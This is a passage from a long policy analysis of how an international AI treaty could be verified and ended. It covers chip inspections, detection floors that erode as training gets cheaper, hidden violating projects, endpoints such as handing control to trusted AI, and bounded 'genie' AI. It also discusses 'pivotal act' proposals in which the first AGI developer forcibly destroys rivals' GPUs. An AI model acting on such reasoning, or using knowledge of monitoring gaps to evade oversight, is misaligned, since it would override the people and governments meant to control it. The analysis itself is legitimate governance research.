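Baker, who did this research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, concluded that the foreseeable problems of checking an AI treaty could be reduced to ones that governments had already managed in nuclear arms control. The strongest widely used checking system for each of the three kinds of nuclear treaty (nonproliferation, arsenal limits and test bans) has no known major failure. That record is encouraging but thin, because only a few governments are known to have attempted a serious violation. Baker also acknowledges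 that the public would not know about a violation that a government had hidden well enough.

Baker's conclusion depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing secrets or creating security holes. It also depends on governments setting up a limited system early, with flexible powers, so that they can close its gaps once they have the political will. The nuclear systems grew this way. IAEA inspectors started with research reactors, and the superpowers let each other inspect medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

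The conclusion assumes training on thousands of specialised chips, the only scale Baker considers. The cost estimates assume that a violator needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year and cannot use ordinary computers instead. Baker briefly notes that a threshold should ideally move as algorithms improve, but does not work out how that would affect inspections.

Baker's formula for random checks can be used to find out. Suppose inspectors pick chips at random from the official records and check that each one is where it should be. To have a probability p of finding at least one missing chip when M out of N are gone, they must examine

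chips examined = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

The table uses a probability of 90 per cent, the rough estimate above of 55 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and an efficiency rate of 3. It treats each H100-equivalent as one chip. Inspectors do four rounds a year, because a training run may last only 90 days.

| Years from now | Chips needed for the run | Chips examined per round | Chips examined per year |
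|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,700 | 4,900 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 2,860 | 44,000 | 177,000 |
| 4 | 320 | 396,000 | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 106 | 1.2 million | 4.8 million |

By Baker's rough count, the IAEA checks about 165,000 seals and other items a year. AI inspectors would match that after two years and do almost ten times as much after four. Baker counted anything under ten times as roughly similar, so the two workloads would count as similar for about four years. That period might be longer if machines could check chips automatically, and shorter if the stock of chips kept growing.

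Random checks also work only on chips that inspectors have on record. To find undeclared data centres, Baker relies on satellites, purchase records, inspections of suspect sites and informants. Satellites stop helping once a dangerous run fits in a data centre too small for them to detect.

Detection would also have to be faster than it sometimes was in the nuclear case. The United States publicly accused Russia of developing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty about five years after the development began. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate in that case, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. An AI developer could finish a forbidden training run and copy the model in a few months.

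### When better detection makes agreement harder

Baker treats protecting secrets as a problem engineers could largely solve in advance. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks better monitoring can make the problem worse.

Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a threshold. To check this, monitors might want to know how many chips each site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and how much data moves between them. They could also use this information to learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. AI tools would help them detect violations, but also infer secrets by combining the data with satellite images and hiring records. The inspected country has to allow for what future tools might find in data it hands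 over today.

A government that fears this will hand over less. The other side then becomes less sure that the government is complying and asks for more access, which makes the government more fearful. Opponents at home can use any remaining doubt to demand stricter checks. Decoupling gave opponents of a test ban such an argument. It was a real technique, but they could assume the conditions most favourable to a cheat and call any remaining risk unacceptable.

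Governments have sometimes broken this cycle in nuclear arms control. The Soviets refused inspections in the early 1970s for fear of spying, but by the late 1980s each superpower was letting the other station 30 monitors outside a missile factory. Under a later treaty, soldiers put soft covers over warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Daley wants a similar method for AI that would let a country prove it had complied and check what else the monitors had learned. Daley says nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state.

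Such procedures also need governments that want an agreement. Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although technology has limited it too. AMC Insights (2026), which scored treaties by how intensively the parties verify them, likewise found that politics explained the unusual cases better than the danger of the weapons did. Daley's example assumes that each country wants warning of the other's progress. If one of them expected a lasting lead, it would have little reason to take part.

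Falling compute requirements would make Daley's problem worse. As long as dangerous runs need large buildings, satellites can do some of the monitoring without anyone's permission. As the runs shrink, monitors need more access to the buildings, records and staff that hold the secrets. Daley accepts that training compute is not "a permanent proxy" for capability and that the parties would have to change what they monitor over time. Each change would reopen the argument about access.

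Daley therefore wants agencies, laboratories and chip companies to start testing monitoring systems together now, in short cycles, before governments settle into fixed positions. The Group of Scientific Experts took two decades to do this for the test ban, a pace Daley thinks would be far too slow for AI.

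## Decide what the agreement is buying time for

A monitoring regime that weakens every year can postpone a dangerous AI system but can't prevent one permanently. Governments that join such a regime need to know roughly what they want to finish before it stops working. Suggestions range from a proven way to make very capable AI safe to a permanent ban, and some would take far longer than others.

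### The choice at the end of a weakening agreement

As dangerous training runs shrink below the size inspectors can find, a hidden project becomes more likely to succeed each year. At some point the parties might be safer building a very capable system themselves, as carefully as they can, than waiting for someone careless to build one in secret. Scher and colleagues write that world leaders under the MIRI agreement might have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. They want the agreement to last as long as necessary but admit that this may not be practical.

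Treaties also end for political reasons. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Advocates of Plan A who have played war games about AI agreements report that the agreements often break down too.

Waiting also prolongs exposure to other dangers. Astral Codex Ten lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the threats that AI might help to prevent. As safety research reduces the risk from AI, these other risks become relatively more important, and eventually another year of delay would add more danger than it removed. The post puts that point decades rather than centuries away.

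### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose that in each year of an agreement there is some probability, p, that a hidden project builds a dangerous system before anyone stops it. The chance that this has happened at least once after t years is

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₜ)

where p₁ is the probability in the first year, p₂ in the second, and so on. Nobody has measured p. The table starts it at one per cent, purely for illustration, and compares a regime that stays equally strong with two that weaken.

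| Years | p stays at 1% | p grows by a tenth each year | p grows by a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| 15 | 14% | 28% | 53% |
| 20 | 18% | 44% | 87% |

The three regimes give similar results over five years, but over twenty years the growth in p matters far more than its starting level. Halving the starting probability in the last column, for instance by searching harder for hidden chips, would give the parties a little under four more years. When g is 3, p growing by a fifth each year is not an extreme assumption, although a violator also needs staff, a method and a reason to cheat.

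The formula treats each year's risk as independent, which may overstate the long-run risk. If the uncertainty is mostly about whether a particular government is cheating at all, ten years without signs of cheating make it somewhat less likely that it is. This is weak evidence, though, because a well-hidden project would also leave no signs.

The same kind of arithmetic shows when to stop waiting, for parties that do intend to build a very capable system one day. Call the chance of catastrophe D if they build it now, D′ if they wait a year first, and H if a hidden project builds it. Waiting lowers the overall danger only if

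D − D′ > p × (H − D′)

For example, suppose that building now carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, another year of safety research would cut this to 19 per cent, and a hidden project would carry an 80 per cent chance. Waiting then makes sense as long as p is below about 1.6 per cent. In the last column of the table, p passes that level in the fourth year. If a year of research cut the danger from 20 to 17 per cent, waiting would make sense until p reached 4.8 per cent, in the tenth year. Faster progress on safety makes it worth keeping the agreement for longer, and the agreement is worth ending early if nobody uses the extra time.

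*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same trade-off on a much shorter timescale. Without a global agreement, a few careful companies with a joint lead of two or six months could pause together, use the lead for safety research on their most advanced systems, and release a new system just before their rivals would have caught up. Those companies can see roughly how far behind their rivals are, whereas the parties to a treaty would have to decide when to end their pause without knowing whether a hidden project exists.

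### Safe methods for building more capable AI

The endpoint that most advocates of a halt have in mind is a dependable way of building AI that does what people want, even when it is much more capable than they are. Researchers call this problem alignment. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest several conditions for lifting the MIRI agreement's restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
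- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems.
- A single development project, which the whole world can monitor, proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might also want solutions to mass unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability. In a conference version of their paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote a shorter test that requires strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

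The last two conditions on the longer list matter because knowing how to build safe AI doesn't stop anyone from building unsafe AI. A hidden project may ignore the safe method if it costs more or takes longer. The agreement could then end only if the first safe systems were strong enough to protect everyone from later unsafe ones, or if monitoring continued in some form.

The main weakness of this endpoint is that nobody knows how long it would take to reach. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last decades. Critics reply that Scher and colleagues sometimes claim a halt must last decades and sometimes only that it might have to, and that only the second claim has good support.

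Researchers would also struggle to show that they had succeeded. A method that works on today's models may fail on a far more capable system, and Scher and colleagues think people could not recover from some failures at that level. An expert consensus would therefore rest partly on theory and tests with weaker systems.

The restrictions could slow the safety research they are meant to make time for. Some supporters of Plan A argue that, besides time, this research needs money, computing power and advanced models to study, and that a ban on AI research would reduce all three. Defenders of the MIRI agreement answer that researchers could ask the governing body for an exception. The technical body could authorise some specialised training runs for narrow safety purposes, according to MIRI's *Summary*. An earlier draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with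 Annotations*, went further by letting a two-thirds majority of the council allow safety evaluations that needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The amount of safety research that could continue would depend on how often officials granted such requests.

### A slow approach that both countries watch

Plan A would approach superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and reach it in 2040. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, companies would have reached it in 2030 without a deal. Cotra describes the basic idea as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in their systems without fearing that the other is cutting corners.

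In Astral Codex Ten's account, the two governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together from the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade they pause, when AI systems are roughly as able as the best human experts. These systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, under constant watch. The endpoint depends on how far anyone could trust that work.

In the scenario, people give AI systems control of the powers that could destroy the agreement or the world, such as nuclear weapons, around 2040, once they are very certain that the systems are aligned. Elected and unelected governments keep making everyday policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten says this is only for the sake of the story. If the AI systems asked for time until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give it to them.

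The time pressure in Plan A therefore ends at the handover, not at superintelligence. Until the handover, a government can leave the deal or a hidden project can catch up, but afterwards trustworthy AI systems would prevent both. Monitoring under such an agreement needs to last only until the handover, which is much shorter than a halt of several decades.

The weakness is that the handover can hardly be undone, and the governments would have to decide on it while their monitoring was getting worse. A leader who fears that a rival's hidden project is two years from success has a strong reason to accept weak evidence that the legal systems are safe. The timetable also leaves little margin, because one reader worked out from the scenario that a hidden project would succeed around 2044, only about four years after the handover. The reader asked why the project would need so long for work that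 racing companies would have done in about a year, especially when it could read all the published research. The AI Futures Project's estimate rests on the small number of chips such a project would have for experiments. If the estimate is too long by even a third, the hidden project would succeed before the handover.

China and the United States could also build one system together. A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, describes a joint laboratory that would train a single base model and then adapt it into American and Chinese versions suited to each country's politics and values. Each country would get roughly half of the chips used to run the models. Otherwise, one country might have the best model but be able to run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival. A fair split would give both governments less reason to cheat, which would lower p directly. However, they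 would have to agree on how to train the base model and how to split the chips, and LawAI calls agreeing on the split perhaps the most ambitious part.

### Defences strong enough to live with

If the world could withstand whatever people might do with a dangerous model, inspectors would no longer have to keep such models rare. Scher and colleagues cite several writers who want to equip defenders first, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. That would include fixing software flaws before attackers find them, improving protection against disease, and making power grids and hospitals harder to disable.

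A halt would make this easier to plan. If the best legal models stopped improving, defenders would know roughly which abilities they had to withstand, because cheaper training would spread those abilities without adding new ones. At a g of 3, defenders would have about five years before almost any determined group could train something like the strong Claude models of 2026. They would have no time to prepare for abilities that open-weight models already have. Under Plan A, the best legal models keep improving, so the defences have to improve too.

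Scher and colleagues support better defences but don't think they would be enough. With some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, they think attacking is cheap and defending is too difficult to be practical. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have an early advantage. For example, someone might eventually secure every important computer system, but models able to attack those systems would probably exist before the work was finished. Scher and colleagues also expect superintelligence to produce new kinds of weapon or manipulation that nobody has prepared for.

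Their reply is strongest for AI that acts on its own and outthinks the people defending against it, and weaker for misuse of existing models, where the attacks are easier to foresee. Better defences could therefore let an agreement relax its rules on models of roughly today's ability, leaving inspectors fewer sites and people to watch, but the ban on much stronger systems would have to stay.

### Making people more capable first

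Some advocates of a halt doubt that today's researchers could solve alignment in any reasonable time, and want to increase human intelligence first. Alexander lists both intelligence enhancement and alignment research as uses of a global pause. Suggested methods of enhancement include choosing or editing the genes of embryos, improving the brains of living adults, connecting brains to computers, and copying a human mind into software.

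The main difficulty with genetic methods is how long they would take. One supporter expects them to work within the next couple of decades. Even if they worked in ten years and the first people to benefit started research at 25, the agreement would need to last at least 35 years. A run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would still need 1,000 H100s after 35 years only if g averaged less than about 1.1. By the estimates given earlier, even a hidden project working alone would probably achieve a higher g.

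Methods for making adults more intelligent would be quicker if they existed. A researcher who was once hopeful about them now thinks they need large breakthroughs in gene editing and in getting the edits into the brain. One member of the Plan A team doubts that connecting brains to computers would make people dramatically more intelligent. Not all of the more intelligent researchers would work on safety, and some might find the efficient training methods that would let a small hidden site succeed.

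Human enhancement makes more sense as a fallback than as the main endpoint. An advocate of Plan A has said that the plan could turn to it if carefully guarded AI systems proved unable to do useful safety research. That option would be ready in time only if governments funded the work from the beginning, because they couldn't make up the lost years later.

### A ban that never ends

Aguirre's *Close the Gates* (2023) argues that people should not train systems better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. It proposes an "indefinite hard limit" on the compute used to train a network and another on how fast a network may run. The second limit would also cover the use of finished models. Alexander describes a similar aim of having governments "fortify" a pause so it can last indefinitely.

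A permanent ban doesn't need anyone to solve alignment, but its yearly risk has to fall. If p stayed at one per cent, the chance of at least one successful violation would reach 63 per cent within a century. If p instead fell steadily, halving every ten years, the total would never exceed about 14 per cent, however long the ban lasted. A ban whose yearly risk stayed constant would eventually fail, so enforcement would have to keep improving even as cheaper chips and better methods made violations easier.

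Monitoring would therefore have to tighten until it covered home computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, stopping progress entirely could require measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse even their own agreement, since it would concentrate AI hardware in a few places and keep track of researchers. They believe the alternative is worse, because if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it, with little to stop them from taking power permanently. This is a good reason to prefer a temporary halt over a race. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, under which the surveillance would have no planned end and each new government would inherit the powers.

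Political support for a ban would also have to last for generations. Every future leader of every powerful country would need to give up the possible benefits of superintelligence, including medical advances and economic growth. Support might weaken if the ban succeeded, because no one would have seen the danger it prevented.

### Whether the MIRI agreement has an exit plan

Supporters of Plan A have complained that the MIRI agreement sets out how to stop but not how to start again. The agreement's defenders reply that it creates a governing body that can change the rules, and that the body's members will know far more than anyone drafting a treaty today. The body could let developers build a system once they made a credible case that it was safe. The defenders think a more detailed plan written now would be guesswork.

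MIRI clearly intends the halt to be temporary. Scher and colleagues end their six-stage path with a period of preparation for superintelligence and then its safe construction. MIRI's summary says the agreement would give the world "breathing room" to coordinate, protect critical infrastructure and study how to design superhuman minds safely. The treaty has a procedure for ending the halt, but its articles contain no test for deciding when to use it. The suggested conditions for lifting restrictions appear only in the discussion around the treaty.

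The procedure also favours leaving things as they are. A fundamental change needs consensus in the Executive Council, so either Washington or Beijing could block it. Scher and colleagues want this to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The earlier draft would have let a 15-member council make most decisions by majority vote. Under the newer version, if Washington believed that alignment was solved and Beijing disagreed, the halt would continue while hidden projects became easier.

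A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries could still take action against it afterwards, including military action, if it tried to build superintelligence. These rules make sense as protection against a race, but they also mean that the two countries can lawfully end the halt only together. If one wanted to build and the other refused, the agreement might end in confrontation.

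Plan A's supporters also make the harder-to-answer point that if the governing body began approving more capable systems one at a time, the world would be following something very like Plan A, but after years of doing less safety research on advanced models. Defenders of the MIRI agreement accept the similarity. They think the two plans share a goal and differ over how far AI should advance before the long pause. The choice between them depends largely on whether AI systems more capable than today's could help with safety research before they became dangerous.

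### The case for leaving the endpoint open

Governments may not need to settle any of this at the start. Scher and colleagues note that treaties commonly have no expiry date. The Chemical Weapons Convention has unlimited duration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A 1947 trade agreement lasted until a new one absorbed its rules in 1994. None of these agreements depended on a description of when countries could safely do without it.

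Leaving the question open would also make it easier to reach an agreement. Someone who wants a permanent ban could sign the same halt as someone who wants superintelligence in 2040, and so could a government that cared mainly about unemployment. If negotiators first had to agree on the right future for humanity, they might never finish. Delay is also valuable in itself, since people would live longer before facing the danger and could learn more about it. Leaders could end a long halt early if they later decided that a shorter one was enough.

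A fixed end date could do harm, because it would give both sides good reason to store chips and train staff for the race that followed. The 2040 date in Plan A is part of a scenario, and a real agreement would do better to use it for planning than to write it into the text.

But the comparison with older treaties is limited, because chemical weapons don't become three times easier to make every year, as dangerous AI capabilities do. Treaties of unlimited duration can also end, as the one banning medium-range missiles did after the United States withdrew in 2019. An open-ended AI agreement might last through the years when people could have prepared, then collapse with nothing ready.

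Governments could leave the endpoint open and still measure how much time they have left. Under the MIRI agreement, the parties would hold a review conference every three years. At each one, they could publish their estimates of the efficiency rate, the detection floor and the progress on each possible endpoint, and decide which work to fund. Three years is a long interval for this, because at a g of 3 the number of chips needed for a dangerous run would fall 27-fold between reviews. Scher and colleagues say the interval may have to be shorter.

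## Judge what bounded AI tasks can add

AI systems could strengthen monitoring, or do some of the work that would let an agreement end. If each system did one defined job and then stopped, governments might get this help without running AI that pursues its own goals. The people who developed the idea were looking for one job that would end the danger, not just for better inspections.

### An AI that does one job and stops

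*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AGI that carries out short-term goals its users give it. For example, if ordered to paint all cars pink, it should do so without going on to fill the universe with pink cars. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas, adds that a limited amount of effort should be enough to complete each order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and calls one that pursues long-term goals without waiting for orders a sovereign.

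A genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users what an unclear order means. Its makers can limit its abilities to what the job needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A genie also has no reason to continue once the job is done, provided its measure of success doesn't keep rising with further effort. Even so, Arbital describes the gain only as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The entry also warns of moral hazard, because whoever gives the orders holds great power for as long as the system is in use.

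In the discussion below the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the restriction adds little safety and imposes a heavy burden, since people would have to take part in every medium- and long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The objection is serious for a genie that runs a company or a war, but it matters less for monitoring, where governments would want inspectors to make the decisions anyway.

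### Whether the job has to end the danger

A safe AI system that does little won't stop others from building a dangerous one. So in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky wants the first developers of AGI to use it to stop everyone else from doing so, and gives burning every GPU (the type of chip used for AI) as an example of how forceful the action must be. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and reports that researchers now use the term for events that win the game or drastically raise the chance of winning.

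The Arbital entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, some good and some fatal. A card that slows the deal by one per cent isn't pivotal, because the aces are still coming. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics isn't pivotal either. The entry counts a world government with a powerful monitoring regime as a borderline case. By this standard, a tool that helps inspectors find smaller sites isn't pivotal, because it only slows AI development.

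Yudkowsky also argues that no task is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop every other developer. Andrew Critch, another researcher on AI risk, agrees but draws a different lesson. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch accepts that some project would eventually build an unsafe AGI if all of them continued, but he doesn't think the first company to succeed should therefore attack the others' hardware. Long before AGI, the company will probably develop abilities that surprise people, and it can show these to influential outsiders, who can help to regulate every developer. A company that secretly planned an attack would frighten its rivals into racing, and would have to hire people willing to carry it out. Critch thinks humanity should have ways to shut down hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies shouldn't plan them.

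*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch's follow-up, describes a scenario in which many states and companies each build part of a network that shuts down any equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would control the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. His questions also apply to a treaty whose thresholds keep falling, because the parties will eventually have to choose between monitoring ordinary computers and giving up on catching small violators.

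Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks the search for a single decisive act is misguided. He argues that safe AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unsafe system would otherwise exploit to grow. He also argues that a company able to restrict the world's computers by force could dictate anything else it liked, so states would treat it as a threat to their existence. Ordinary policy seems more promising to him, although an agreement reached that way would be an unusual success by historical standards.

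Much of this disagreement is about politics. One commenter on Critch's first essay wrote that supporters of a pivotal act aren't making a logical mistake but are much more pessimistic about persuading governments. Critch's position has gained a little ground since then, because Yudkowsky's own institute now proposes the MIRI agreement, which would be a joint process among states. To be useful to a monitoring regime, a bounded task has to give people enough time to finish something pivotal, but it doesn't have to be pivotal itself.

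### Searching images and records

The search for undeclared sites is the first part of monitoring to fail, so a tool that improved it would help most. One task with a clear end would be to examine every recent satellite image of a country and list the buildings most likely to hold AI chips. Another would be to use sales, customs and electricity records to trace the 3.36 million chips that Epoch AI left under "other" to their current owners.

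The image task becomes much harder as sites shrink, because there are more innocent sites to rule out. A test that wrongly flags one per cent of innocent sites is good enough when there are 2,000 of them, since it raises only 20 false alarms. To raise no more than 20 among a million, it could flag only one in 50,000, a rate 500 times lower. An AI system can check every image without tiring as people do, but it can't distinguish sites that look the same in the images.

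Inspectors can visit the sites on the list, but they can't check sites the system left out, which matters if one party built the system or if the system is untrustworthy. They could estimate how many sites it misses by testing it on small data centres whose locations they already know. If it recognised all of 22 such sites, they could be 90 per cent confident that it finds at least nine in ten sites of that kind. Clymer's test included four small sites, far too few for this. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the system can find sites whose owners deliberately hid them.

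Koopmanschap and Barten suggest future work on new and combined detection methods, but warn against putting all the research effort there, since progress may be easier on the other parts of monitoring. They leave open whether existing methods fail at small sizes because nobody has tried hard enough or because no method can tell small sites apart.

A system that can find a hidden data centre from a country's electricity and purchase records can probably also find a dissident's printing shop. Giving the system a narrow task limits this risk of abuse only if somebody controls what else the operator may ask it to do.

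### Checking what chips are running

Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list the research problems that engineers have to solve first. They don't assign any of them to AI, but several would make good bounded tasks:

- Given a scan of a finished chip and its design files, decide whether the two match, so that nobody has added a secret way around the monitoring.
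- Given the data passing between a cluster's chips, decide whether the cluster ran only the work its owner declared.
- Given a job and a description of the hardware, predict how hard the chips should work and how much power they should draw, so that a mismatch reveals hidden work.

Faster progress on these would shorten the time a treaty has to keep data centres switched off. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), MIRI's technical governance team proposes a verification system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres.

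AI could also make up for a shortage of staff. AMC Insights reports that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would be trying to hire these engineers, but it would need fewer of them if software did the routine checks.

None of this lowers the detection floor, because it concerns sites that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues study only cases in which thousands of chips run for months.

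### Proving that monitoring software works

The best evidence for any of these tasks comes from software. Governments would have to let programs written by a rival run beside their most valuable computers, and would want to be sure that the programs did only their job. Ordinary tests check only some inputs, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Formal verification used to be far too slow for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system.

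Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. The team took the libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs test programs on random inputs to find crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish normally for every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it had to repair some libraries before it could complete the proofs.

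The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody needs to read them, because a separate program checks each step. That is very useful between rivals, since Chinese officials wouldn't have to trust an American model that wrote a proof, as long as they trusted the checker and understood the statement it had checked.

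The weak point of a formal proof is now the statement being proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the method but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Claude's proofs cover single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and "never crashes" is a much simpler property than "reports every forbidden training run". To prove that a system reports every forbidden run, both governments would first have to agree on an exact definition of one, including how to count the work done on a downloaded model.

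### What one improvement buys

The value of a better search tool depends on how fast the requirement falls. By the formula used earlier, a run that needs N chips today drops below a detection floor of F chips after ln(N ÷ F) ÷ ln(g) years. If an AI system lets monitors find sites k times smaller, F becomes F ÷ k, and detection lasts for

t = ln(N ÷ F) ÷ ln(g) + ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

The last term is what the tool adds:

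time bought = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

| Sites monitors can find become | g = 1.3 | g = 1.9 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times smaller | 2.6 years | 1.1 years | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 times smaller | 8.8 years | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times smaller | 17.6 years | 7.2 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |

At the historical g of 3, lowering the detection floor tenfold adds about 2.1 years. The gain doesn't depend on the starting requirement or the old floor, so uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous system takes today doesn't change it, unless the run is already too small to find. For example, the MIRI agreement's ban begins at 257 chips, so a tool that lowered the floor from 10,000 chips to 1,000 wouldn't help enforce the ban at that threshold. The floor would have to fall about 39-fold before the tool added any time.

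The same formula applies to the cost of inspections. The number of chips inspectors must sample rises by a factor of g each year, so software that made each check ten times cheaper would offset 2.1 years of growth. If the world's stock of chips also kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the software would offset only one year of growth.

The table somewhat overstates the time for satellite searches because it ignores improvements in hardware. If chips' work per watt rose 30% each year, the 2.1 years would shrink to 1.7.

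The time gained becomes unlimited only if g falls to 1, meaning that nobody finds a more efficient method again. Slowing research still helps a great deal, because the same tool gains more than four times as much time at a g of 1.3 as at a g of 3. Better detection and limits on research therefore reinforce each other.

An AI system that can invent new detection methods can probably also invent new training methods, so the two uses can work against each other. Suppose monitors can find sites of 1,000 chips, which gives them three years at a g of 3, and a new tool would extend that to five years. If violators used the same AI system to speed up their own research, and g rose to 6.5, the extra two years would disappear.

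### Improving detection again and again

If one improvement gives monitors two years, they could make another in that time. To keep pace, they need a tenfold improvement every ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years, or every 25 months if g is 3 and every year if g is 10.

There is good evidence that AI can repeat some kinds of task quickly. Anthropic and Theorem verified 123 libraries in one project. Eight days after they announced it, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering an entire program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Human experts guided that work, and its goal is a reusable method.

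But these are proofs about software, and nobody has shown a series of improvements in finding hidden buildings. Such a series would also have to end, because four tenfold improvements would lower the detection floor from 10,000 chips to a single chip. At a g of 3, a run that takes 25,700 H100s today would fit on one H100 after 9.2 years, early in 2036. At a g of 1.9 that would happen late in 2042, and at a g of 10 in spring 2031. Better detection could not extend monitoring past these dates, even if every improvement arrived on time. Only the date for a g of 1.9 falls after 2040, when Plan A would hand control to trusted AI systems.

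Politics could slow these improvements further. AMC Insights notes that the 1997 chemical weapons inspection rules still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. It contrasts this with AI, whose abilities change every six to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their methods continually. Both governments would have to consent to each new tool, and each tool would show the monitors more than the last. Repeated improvement is therefore plausible for checking declared chips but only an assumption for hidden sites.

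### If the requirement stops falling

The formula assumes that the training requirement keeps falling. If it reached a minimum, a tool that lowered the floor below that minimum would solve the problem permanently instead of delaying it for a fixed time.

Rough estimates based on the human brain show how much this reply depends on the minimum number of chips a dangerous system needs. If the minimum were 160 chips, monitors would need to lower today's floor about 60-fold. If it were two chips, they would need to lower it 5,000-fold. The high estimate of about 16,000 chips is already above the floor, so monitors would seem to need no improvement.

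Even the high estimate is less reassuring than it appears, because its 16,000 chips assume a 90-day run. A violator who trained for a year would need only about 4,000. Newer hardware would do the same work with less power, so sites could keep getting smaller in satellite images even after algorithms stopped improving. Monitors would need a minimum site size that holds for both slow runs and the best future chips.

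No one has measured such a minimum, so this reply rests on an assumption. The assumption would be worth testing because researchers could look for the minimum without building anything dangerous, and governments could use a firm result to decide whether to invest in detection at all.

### Whether people could finish in the time bought

The time might be enough if people used it to reach an endpoint. To see what that would take, turn the formula round. Buying T years requires an improvement of

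k = gᵀ

At a g of 3, gaining five years takes a 243-fold improvement, which would lower the floor from 10,000 chips to about 40. Gaining ten years would take a 59,000-fold improvement, which is impossible because the floor can't go below one chip. At a g of 1.5, the low end of the rough estimate for a hidden site working alone, gaining ten years takes only a 58-fold improvement.

This reply is weaker on how much time people need, because nobody knows how long alignment research would take. Genetic enhancement would take 35 years or more, so a single tenfold improvement would be enough only if g averaged less than about 1.07.

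Extra time still has some value even when nobody can promise a result. If each year brought a five per cent chance of reaching an endpoint, for example, 2.1 more years would give about a ten per cent chance, and the 3.6 years that the same tool adds at a g of 1.9 would give 17 per cent. The extra years would add nothing if nobody was working towards an endpoint. The calculation of how much time a tool adds is therefore firm, but the chance that people finish within that time is speculative.

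### Tasks that contribute to an endpoint

A bounded task could also do some of the work the time is meant for. Christiano expects AI systems to greatly speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, by proposing ideas, spotting their flaws and suggesting repairs. He adds that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so people could use the ideas without trusting the system.

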